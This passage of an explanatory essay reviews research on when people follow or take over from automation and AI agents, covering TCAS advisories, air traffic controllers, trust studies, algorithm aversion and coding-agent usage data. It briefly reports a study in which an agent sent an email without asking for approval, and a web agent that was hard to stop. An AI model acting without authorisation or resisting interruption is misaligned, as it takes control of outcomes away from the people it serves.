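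To pass the first of the two tests, an aircraft had to be moving at the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Only 38% passed, while 24% responded too weakly, 5% responded too strongly, and 34% were moving in the opposite direction.

Even a good pilot can fail this test. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g (about 2.45 metres per second squared). Going from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second) then takes another 3.1 seconds. The total is 8.1 seconds, which is just too late, and a pilot who was climbing when the advisory came would need longer.

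The second test counted pilots as following the instruction if they were changing speed as quickly as these assumptions allow. By this measure, 55% were following at eight seconds, 31% were responding weakly, 9% showed no response and only 1% had moved further in the wrong direction. Most of the apparent disobedience in the first test came from aircraft that were still slowing down.

About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet beyond. The crew know that they are about to stop, but TCAS lacks this information and calculates the risk from how fast the two aircraft are closing. Many people in aviation believe that pilots often delay their response until they reach the assigned altitude, and Michalski and Drozdowski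 think this may explain some of the late responses they saw. However, a pilot who delays cannot be sure that the other crew will also stop where they should.

Pilots did worse with instructions to climb or descend. Under the more generous test, 30% were following a climb instruction at eight seconds and 34% a descend instruction. Radar showed no response to 24 of 38 such instructions when the aircraft was flying level, compared with 39 of 232 when it was already climbing or descending. A crew in level flight will usually be at the altitude the controller gave them, so obeying TCAS means leaving it. That would fit the pattern in the disaster game, where people followed instructions that disturbed little and did not follow the others. But 38 is a small sample, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not look into the pilots' reasons.

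In the four close encounters where the crew followed a single descend instruction, the aircraft were separated vertically by an average of 407 feet. In the two where the crew did the opposite, the average was 60 feet. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is what one would expect.

### What pilots give as their reasons

The EUROCONTROL survey asked pilots why they had not followed advisories. It collected 3,800 voluntary responses from pilots in 90 countries, covering the five years to 2017. About 36% of respondents had received an advisory in that time, and the researchers estimated that pilots had not followed around 11% of them.

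This is far below the 45% who missed even the generous radar standard. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because only 10% of the radar cases showed no response or an opposite one. A pilot who responded a little too gently may well remember following the instruction. Volunteers may also under-report their own failures.

The most common reason, given for 45% of the advisories that pilots did not follow, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In 15% of cases the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. *TCAS RA Survey* counts about 38% of the cases as possibly legitimate, including advisories that were false or caused by closely spaced runways, but it does not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

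A pilot who can see another aircraft does not necessarily have better evidence than the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and the pilot cannot see what the other crew have been told to do. In November 2011, a controller misread a radar label and cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards another 757. TCAS told the Finnair crew to climb and the other crew to descend. The Finnair crew kept descending, and later reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had started to descend as instructed, and TCAS then had to reverse their instruction to a climb.

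The Finnair crew's decision therefore changed what the other crew had to do, when a second change of direction was especially unwelcome. A driver who ignores a satnav seldom affects what other drivers have to do. This effect on others is a good reason to require pilots to follow TCAS even when they believe they know better.

Manufacturers have tried to reduce the need for that decision. Airbus offers one function that cuts the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly the required manoeuvre through the autopilot or its guidance display. The first is more relevant here because with fewer advisories, there are fewer that can seem to contradict the crew's plan.

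### Advice that matches a controller's own method

Two aircraft on crossing tracks can usually be separated in several safe ways, and an air traffic controller may prefer to turn one behind the other where the software would turn it in front. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Center for Human Performance Research asked whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of solving the problem. They call this match in both the solution and the reasoning behind it strategic conformance.

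In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) ran simulations with 16 professional air traffic controllers. The controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own strategies.

The matching advice replayed solutions that the controllers themselves had used earlier, although they believed it came from software. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, reports that controllers rejected 61 of 256 such replays, or 23.8%. A difference in goals is unlikely to explain these rejections, since the controllers were rejecting their own earlier solutions.

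In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for other explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller first solved the same conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios in between to keep them from recognising it. Two aircraft were approaching at right angles, and the controller could change their headings or speeds but not their altitudes. Two weeks later the controllers met the conflict again, this time with advice that sometimes matched their own usual solution and sometimes matched a colleague's different but acceptable one. The researchers told them that the advice would always work but might not be the best option.

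The trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice (77.8%) in their own style and 12 of 18 (66.7%) in a colleague's style, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced controllers accepted 19 out of 20 regardless of style, so their results cannot show whether style had an effect. Some of them said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, which suggests that compliance is not a reliable sign of agreement, just as non-compliance is not a reliable sign of defiance.

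In half of their trials, the trainees used a richer display that showed the safe headings at every possible speed, not just the current one. They said it made the reasons for the advice easier to understand, but it did not change how much advice they accepted. The two displays may have been too similar to make a difference. The richer one also showed the traffic around an aircraft without necessarily showing why the software recommended one safe solution over another.

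The experienced controllers were given identical solutions, some labelled as a human controller's advice and some as automated. Afterwards they rated the advice labelled as human as slightly safer and closer to their own approach. Only four or five people took part in this comparison, so it only hints that labelling advice as automated can make it seem less like one's own.

A person's preference can be hard to identify. Ten of the 14 controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one measure. Whether a controller counted as consistent depended on whether the researchers looked at which aircraft turned, the direction of the turn or which aircraft passed behind. Seven controllers always sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve this conflict, none of the 14 chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. Software could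 not have matched both what these seven controllers did and what they said they preferred.

Westin and colleagues think ordinary variation could explain the rejected replays, or that the earlier experiment had matched the advice to the wrong feature of each controller's style. They suggest that new software start with advice that closely matches the user's style and move towards better solutions as trust grows. They also see a drawback in personalised advice, because controllers hand traffic over to each other and need to understand what a colleague was doing.

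### When the reasons are hidden

These cases differ in whether the person's goals were really at odds with the instruction, and in whether the person could see the reason for it. The combinations look like this:

| | Reason visible | Reason hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals aligned** | The person can see how the instruction helps, and has a reason to follow it | The instruction may look like an obstacle, and the person may refuse help they would have wanted |
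| **Goals opposed** | The person can see the conflict, and may refuse or bargain | The person may follow without realising what it costs them, or may notice the cost and not know its cause |

The Tupolev crew and the Cargo teams that put staying together first were both in the top right cell. Neither group was given the reason for the instruction, so they inferred its purpose from the only evidence they had, its immediate effect. The order to climb undid the descent the crew had just begun, and the call sending one player elsewhere broke up the team.

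An explanation can move people from the top right cell to the top left if it arrives in time. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the instruction to climb and the collision, and spent some of that time talking to the controller. A few words about the other aircraft's manoeuvre might have been enough, but a full account of the calculation would have been useless. When there is no time for even a few words, people have to agree beforehand which instruction takes priority. Controllers also need less explanation when the advice matches how they would have solved the problem themselves.

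Explanation works differently in the bottom row. Suppose an electricity company pays a household £1 to let the temperature rise by two degrees for three hours, and the household values each degree of cooling at 50p an hour. The household would lose £3 worth of comfort (2 × 3 × £0.50) for £1, so it has a good reason to override the thermostat. A message about high demand on the grid changes neither the payment nor the value of the lost comfort, so the household still has that reason after reading it.

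The message could still change the decision in some households. One family might learn that their own power could fail if demand stayed high, so their goals were closer to the company's than they had thought. Another might care enough about the grid to give up £2 worth of comfort. For everyone else, the company would have to pay more, shorten the event or accept the override.

Explanations may even increase the number of overrides. A family who don't know about the event might assume that the heat is too much for the air conditioning and tolerate the discomfort. If the company tells them it has changed the setting, they know there is a change to override.

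## How people decide whether to follow the agent or take over

One operator may switch off a confusing controller that another would leave running. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray explained such differences by how much operators trust the automation and how confident they are of doing the job by hand. In their account, people choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust.

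In this research, trust is an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Self-confidence is a person's estimate of how well they would do the task by hand. Either can be wrong, so people may act as Lee and Moray describe and still make a bad choice.

### The pasteurisation plant

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) tested the idea in four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. Operators could leave the work to the plant's three automatic controllers or do it by hand, and they rated their trust and self-confidence throughout the experiment.

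In the first experiment, a fault affected trust for several trials, so an operator might still distrust a controller that was working properly again.

For the second experiment, Lee fitted a statistical model that used changes in trust and self-confidence to predict when operators would use the automation. The model also allowed for each operator's bias towards or away from automation. It explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, depending on which of the three controllers was involved. The same model also described what operators did in the third experiment, which had different faults. Operators' biases also matched their general attitudes to automation.

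These figures are very high, but Lee's model followed the same people over time and took their biases into account, so they don't mean that anyone could predict a stranger's choices from two ratings. The link between trust and use is much weaker when researchers compare one person with another. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists three such correlations from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. All three are slightly negative, between −0.17 and −0.23, and with only 18 operators they are too small to distinguish from zero. A trust rating of seven may mean different things to different people, but if one person's rating falls from seven to four, something has probably changed.

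In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. An operator with doubts can keep the controller running and watch it more closely instead of taking over. A simple comparison of trust and self-confidence leaves out this option.

### Later tests of the account

Patton's dissertation reviews the studies that measured both trust and use. The average correlation was about 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people.

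Patton then tested Lee and Moray's account on larger groups. In the first of three experiments, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full, while also matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An aid displayed "DISPATCH" over the truck when it was time to send it, and was right in 13 out of 15 trials. The students practised with and without the aid, then chose whether to have it on for another round. They made this choice once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

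Students who never switched the aid on trusted it less than the others did and had more confidence in themselves. The gap between the two ratings was also widest in this group, as Lee and Moray would have expected. However, the students' average self-confidence was about a point higher than their average trust on ten-point scales, and more than half of them still chose the aid each time. Patton also cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves did not always work by hand. The size of the gap seems to matter, but people don't necessarily switch to manual as soon as their self-confidence exceeds their trust.

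Patton asked for the ratings after each choice, so that the questions would not prompt students to think about trust before deciding. But the choice may have affected the ratings, since someone who has just done a task by hand may feel more confident about it.

Self-confidence was also a poor guide to performance. Students dispatched 57% of trucks on time with the hard codes and 63% with the easy ones, but their confidence in dispatching and their use of the aid hardly changed. In the second experiment, students looked for hostile ships on a screen. Neither the less accurate students nor those the aid helped most used it significantly more. Students did use the aid more with 20 ships on the screen than with five.

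In the third experiment, which used the same task, use of the aid correlated at −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.12 with trust, which correspond to about 8% and 1% of the variation. Patton concludes that researchers have focused too much on trust and too little on what people think of their own abilities. That seems fair, although even self-confidence leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Contrary to Patton's expectations, students who had first done the warehouse task by hand were more likely to choose the aid later than students who had started with it. The gap between trust and self-confidence did not explain this. Perhaps doing the task alone had shown them how hard it was to watch a truck and match codes at the same time.

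At least one early finding about trust has failed to replicate. Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant and reported that trust in a machine begins as faith and only later rests on its dependability and predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) put undergraduates through the same procedure and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure. The failure concerns how trust develops, so it does not refute the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence, but it is a reason to be careful with results from small groups of people running the same simulated plant.

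### Disuse and algorithm aversion

Two of the field's standard terms, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means over-relying on automation, by following or leaving alone an agent that the person should have checked or stopped. Disuse means not using automation when it would have given a better result. Parasuraman and Riley thought that trust, mental workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but that use is difficult to predict because the factors interact and individuals differ so much. Patton's small correlations support this view.

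Refusing to use an agent is disuse only if the agent would have done better. The operators at the Mandan refinery were probably right to turn off a controller whose models were badly inaccurate.

Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much of the disuse of automation. Even a good detector can cause this problem when faults are rare. Suppose a machine develops a fault in one hour out of every 1,000, and its alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds by mistake in only 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 faults, but it will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 normal hours. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, will be real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will also ignore warnings of real faults that could wreck the machine.

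Seeing an agent make mistakes can also lead to disuse. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. However, people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its output.

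In these experiments, the participants who rejected the model most often were those who had seen more of its results, so not seeing enough doesn't fully explain why people take over. They had seen the model's errors, but not necessarily why it made them or why it was still the better choice. Muir and Moray similarly found that any sign of incompetence in their plant significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A display that shows more of an agent's activity will also show more of its harmless mistakes.

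People apply some of the same reasoning to each other. *The dynamics of trust* reports two process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners. In the first, trust was related to task allocation in a similar way for both, but less strongly for human partners.

### A simple decision rule

The following rule combines the person's opinion of the agent, their opinion of themselves and the work each option takes. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

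Following the agent is worth the perceived chance that it is right, multiplied by the value of success, minus the cost of interpreting what it is doing. Working by hand is worth the person's perceived chance of success, multiplied by the same value, minus the effort. Suppose that success is worth 10 points:

| Option | Perceived chance of success | Chance × value | Cost or effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
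| Work by hand | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Follow a legible agent | 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Follow the same agent made opaque | 0.7 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The person follows the agent when it is legible but takes over when it is opaque, although it is equally reliable in both cases. If it is really right nine times out of ten, following the opaque agent would have been worth 7 points, even with the extra work of interpreting it (0.9 × 10 − 2). The person gets 6 by taking over, so this is a case of disuse.

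Opacity makes the agent harder to interpret and lowers the person's estimate of how often it is right. Neither effect alone would be enough to make the person take over, which scores 6. If the agent became harder to interpret but the person still believed it was right 90% of the time, following would score 7. If the person's estimate fell to 70% but the agent stayed easy to interpret, following would score 6.5.

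The rule can also be written as a threshold. Let *p* be the perceived chance that the agent is right, *s* the person's perceived chance of success by hand, *c* the cost of interpretation, *e* the effort of manual work and *V* the value of success. The person follows the agent when:

*p* > *s* + (*c* − *e*) / *V*

If interpreting the agent takes as much effort as doing the work, the last term is zero and the person compares trust with self-confidence, as Lee and Moray proposed. If the agent is easy to follow and the work is hard, the threshold is lower. For the legible agent, it is 0.8 + (0.5 − 2) / 10, or 0.65. This could be why many of Patton's students chose an aid they trusted less than themselves. They had a second task to do, and reading one red word took very little effort.

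Some experimental evidence supports counting manual effort as a factor in this decision. *Automation* describes a study by Roy and colleagues in which people operated a simulated crane and chose between automation and manual control. Their choice depended on both how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy they found the task to do themselves.

Effort should include whatever else the person could be doing. Patton points out that drivers who have no doubts about their driving may still switch on a car's automation because they want to eat breakfast on the way to work. Most laboratory experiments don't capture this because participants have nothing else to do.

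### When opacity keeps people following

The rule assumes that people try to understand the agent before they decide. If they don't, they spend no effort interpreting it, so following the opaque agent scores 7 (0.7 × 10), which is better than taking over. People may therefore either follow a hard-to-understand agent or take over from it, depending on whether they try to understand it.

A driver who follows satellite navigation past a road sign and into a river has probably not considered how reliable the device is. The device gives one short instruction at a time, which is easy to carry out, and doesn't show how old its map is. To check the instruction, the driver would have to look at the road sign and think about the route, which is the work the device was meant to save.

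In a related tendency called automation bias, people assume that the automation is good enough, or better than they are, and stop checking it closely. In the first RoboLeader experiment, for example, people who could not see the agent's reasons accepted more of its bad advice.

People tend to depend more on automation when their workload is high. Most of the studies that Patton cites found this as tasks became harder, though a couple found the opposite. The illustration shows how it could happen. Doubling the effort of manual work lowers its score from 6 to 4, below the opaque agent's 5, so the person now follows the agent even though they trust it no more than before.

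A person has to notice a problem before trust, self-confidence or effort can lead them to take over. In 1995, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. The crew did not intervene because they did not know anything was wrong.

Some crews notice a problem and carry on anyway. Woods and Sarter describe "going sour" accidents, in which an event that looks minor and that the crew could recover from becomes a serious hazard through a series of small errors and misunderstandings between the crew and the automation. Investigators traditionally classify some of these accidents as controlled flight into terrain, meaning that a working aircraft flies into the ground. Woods and Sarter suggest that "managed flight into terrain" would be more accurate, because the automation is flying the aircraft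 while the crew supervise it.

The pilots who described struggling with a mode they could have clicked off were in a milder version of this situation. They had noticed the problem and could fly the aircraft, so both the original account and the illustrative rule seem to predict that they would take over. One possible explanation is that they judged each attempt separately. A pilot who thinks one more button press will fix the mode expects to lose only a little by trying, perhaps 0.5 points. Following then scores 6.5 (0.7 × 10 − 0.5), slightly better than flying by hand. After six failed attempts, the pilot has lost 3 points trying to save 2, and the next attempt still looks worthwhile.

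Training can break this cycle by giving pilots a fixed point at which to stop trying. The advice to learn "when to click it off" is useful because pilots then don't have to judge, during a descent, whether one more attempt is likely to be enough.

### Stakes and time

Test pilots seem to demand more of automation as the danger increases. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Tests in Canada between 2021 and 2023 produced about 200 hours of data. A safety pilot could disconnect the system at any time and fly by hand.

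Wang and colleagues describe the pilot's decision with two lines on a graph, one for the pilot's trust in the system and one for a threshold, the trust that the situation requires. The pilot takes over when the threshold rises above the pilot's trust. The threshold was very low on the ground, where the aircraft was slow and little could go wrong. It rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch, and was highest during landing.

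The illustrative rule gives a similar result. If success is worth 100 points instead of 10 and nothing else changes, the threshold for the legible agent rises from 0.65 to 0.785. At higher stakes, saving a little effort is a poor reason to use an agent that seems less likely to succeed than the person.

The pilots also sometimes chose to taxi by hand because the system accelerated and braked too gently for their liking. The engineers thought the system was working as designed, but the pilots wanted to get to the runway. This conflict was about how to do the job and had little to do with safety or understanding.

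Pilots also preferred to be at the controls during tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft back and forth, and they tolerated larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves. Neither self-confidence nor poor visibility fully explains this, because the pilots knew what the system was going to do and accepted that it would do it more precisely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective sense of control and the physical stress of the movements reduced trust.

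The study can illustrate the idea of a trust threshold but cannot really test it. Two pilots and three engineers estimated their trust afterward from recordings, using the moment the pilot disconnected the system as part of their evidence. A graph of those estimates will naturally show trust falling below the threshold when the pilot takes over. Several of the researchers also worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system.

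Drivers often have much less time to decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled how drivers respond when an automated car suggests an action, such as overtaking or avoiding a collision. They asked 315 people to rate, on a 21-point scale, how much they would gain or lose in different situations, then weighted these ratings by the system's accuracy to work out the best decision. Suppose a warning is right 80% of the time, and a driver rates obeying a correct warning as a gain of 8 and obeying a false one as a loss of 4. Obeying is then worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4, or 5.6.

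Two groups of 54 people then made such decisions in a driving simulator. When they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best available, judged by their own values. With less time, they tended to do whatever seemed safest, such as always avoiding the other car, regardless of what the system suggested.

A driver in a hurry may therefore ignore a suggestion without forming any opinion of it. The car would record the same refusal if the driver had considered the advice for five seconds and rejected it. However, the experiments don't show how opacity affects these decisions, because the system gave drivers its accuracy at the start, and few drivers have that information about their own cars.

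### Sensitive tasks on the web

People often decide whether to rely on a web agent before it has done anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts about problems with such agents and interviewed 14 users. One interviewee would not use an agent for tasks involving sensitive business documents. Others intervened manually when an action looked risky, or wanted the agent to wait for confirmation before any sensitive operation.

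Part of the reason was that users could not see what happened to their data. One was unsure whether an agent would use a stored password to make a payment. Another asked whether an agent that had logged in to an account would stay logged in. An agent might book a cheap train ticket correctly 99 times out of 100 and still not be worth using if the one failure could expose a bank account. The illustrative rule counts every failure as zero. For sensitive tasks, a person would also have to subtract the harm a failure could do, which is hard to estimate when the agent is opaque.

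Many complaints were about speed. Users said that agents took two or three times as long as doing the task by hand, and one said an agent spent over two hours on a task that the user could have done in three minutes. These users might go back to manual control even if they fully understood and trusted the agent.

In other cases the user had little choice but to take over. An interviewee booking tickets had to complete the tests that websites use to block automated visitors, because the agent could not. That is closer to a handover than to a reversion. Conversely, one interviewee had considerable difficulty stopping an agent partway through a task. Someone in that position may leave the agent running even though they would rather take over.

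Zhang and colleagues searched for posts about mistakes and faults, so the study can't show how common any of this is. Users who were happy to give an agent their credit card had less reason to write such posts. Web agents have also improved since 2025, which may have resolved some of the complaints about speed, but users would not learn where their data goes from better performance alone.

### Experienced users of coding agents

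The largest body of current evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can read and edit files and run commands. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

As users gained experience, they more often approved all of the agent's actions automatically, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

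The rise in both figures suggests that delegation and intervention are not opposites. Anthropic attributes it to a change in how users supervise. A beginner who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops and waits. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Similarly, operators in Lee's fourth experiment could keep a controller running and vary how often they checked it.

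Most of these interruptions don't seem to be attempts to take over. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue independently | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
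| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the two 7% categories clearly describe people going back to manual work, and in one of those the agent had already been useful. The largest group redirected the agent and presumably let it carry on. Claude Code users can do this easily by stopping it and typing a sentence, whereas a pilot may be able to correct the automation only by disconnecting it.

These figures have other possible explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so the experienced group excludes anyone who distrusted Claude Code and went back to writing code by hand after a week.

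Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that experts delegated more work per instruction than novices in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Lee and Moray's account would suggest the reverse, because experts have good reason to be confident in themselves. Claude used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise in the task, as distinct from experience with the tool. A typical instruction from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. The difference shrank but remained after the researchers controlled for the type of work and its estimated value, among other things.

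Experts are probably more confident of doing the work by hand, which means a higher *s* in the illustrative rule and favours manual work. But they can also give more precise instructions, which makes the agent more likely to succeed (a higher *p*), and they need less effort to judge its output (a lower *c*). Both of these favour the agent, and for coding agents they seem to outweigh the higher *s*.

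When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic counts a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Some of these users may have gone on to write the code themselves, but people who don't know how to do a task can't take it over, so their alternative to following the agent may be to give up.

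Programmers also have an unusual advantage because they can often find an agent's mistakes quickly by testing the code. An experienced user can therefore let Claude Code work alone for several minutes and still catch many of its errors before they do damage. Anthropic expects people to adopt this kind of supervision more slowly in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. For example, a small-business owner who asks an agent to prepare a tax return may not learn of an error until the tax office writes to her a year later.

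## What taking over restores, what it costs, and the controls in between

A business owner who no longer trusts an agent with her tax return can do the next one herself. She then decides what goes on the form, so she regains control of the outcome. Sorting through the receipts also shows her how the business is doing. She no longer has to work out what the agent did and why, which is some relief.

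A person may take over for only one of these benefits. Moran and colleagues mention both understanding and command of the situation, but Cargo could not separate them. The difference matters to designers because a clearer display might satisfy someone who wants to understand the situation but would do little for someone who wants to influence the result.

### Control of the outcome

The evidence is strongest for control of the outcome, and much of it comes from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it err, and they looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In its three studies, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. They chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly, and they forecast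 better as a result.

These participants knew nothing about how the algorithm worked, which may be the only reason they wanted control. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people, who estimated how many bikes a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They could use a model whose forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average, when average demand was 190. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or do without it. Another could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely.

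Within each group, some people also saw how the model worked. Few real agents could be as transparent as this model. It adds up a separate contribution from each of six factors, such as temperature and time of day, so six graphs show everything it does.

Letting people change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes made them significantly more likely to use it, even though its average error was larger than that. The graphs made a small difference that was not statistically significant, but only 180 people had to choose whether to use the model, so the graphs may have had an effect too small to detect. People also chose only once, before their first forecast, so the experiment did not test what they do when an agent confuses them halfway through a task.

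*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes earlier research with a similar result. Letting people choose a forecasting model or its settings can make them more satisfied and lead them to adjust the forecasts less. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they do not always pick the best one.

A study of a current agent suggests that people may want control even when the agent does well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send email. The students rated each task from 1 to 5:

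| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still expected a check, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

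Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which the person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. In an automation surprise, by contrast, the person does not understand what the automation is doing. The agent only recommended an assignment file to submit, but it sent the email itself, and nobody could take that back. The stakes alone do not explain the regret over the email, since submitting the wrong assignment could be worse than sending a clumsy email.

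The study does not entirely separate control from understanding. The email task also had the lowest ratings for success and for knowing in advance what the agent would do, though the differences in advance knowledge were not statistically significant. A preview would have helped with both understanding and control, because students could have read the email and then changed it. The agent also used a test account and made-up documents, so students had less to lose than they would in real life.

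### A picture of the situation

Doing a job by hand can give a person a better picture of it, but the picture takes time to form. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) explains that operators who run a process manually remember its readings along with their own predictions and decisions about it, which help them decide what to do next. Some arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

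An operator who takes over suddenly has had no such half-hour. They may therefore be poorly informed for the first few minutes, even if taking over improves their understanding by the end of the shift. This supports the idea that manual control can restore understanding but does not show that people take over for that reason.

In a discussion of skill and job satisfaction, Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Watching an automated plant is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators no practice at the work they may suddenly have to do. The night operators may have understood the process but wanted something to do or a chance to keep up their skills.

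### Relief from interpreting the agent

Checking an agent can take more effort than ignoring it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their workload.

Current agents can produce far more to check. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The person could probably find the answer sooner with a list of birthplaces and a map.

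Both cases show why someone might want relief, but not how often people take over to get it. Of the three benefits, only control of the outcome has direct experimental evidence that it changes whether people use an agent. But those experiments mostly measured choices made in advance or a wish for approval, not takeovers.

### What taking over costs

Taking over can be dangerous when automation has been masking a problem, such as ice on one wing. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, its correction may disappear too. The pilot then has to find the right correction by hand while the aircraft is already rolling.

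Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. They point out that in a good human crew, the pilot who was flying would mention that the aircraft was becoming harder to keep level. Bainbridge likewise warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously. A gradual decline is harder for a person to notice, though it may seem safer.

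People's physical skills also fade when they stop using them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and sends the process back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a novice after taking over. They may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

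People mostly need to take over when something has gone wrong, so the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the skills. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice in a simulator if that was impractical. Some unnecessary takeovers may therefore be worthwhile despite their immediate drawbacks, because they keep people in practice.

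How quickly a person has to act affects which of these problems matter most. The standard assumption gives trained pilots five seconds to react even to a short TCAS instruction, and a person who must also diagnose a fault will need longer. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can deal with a failure that unfolds within a few seconds. She thought that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

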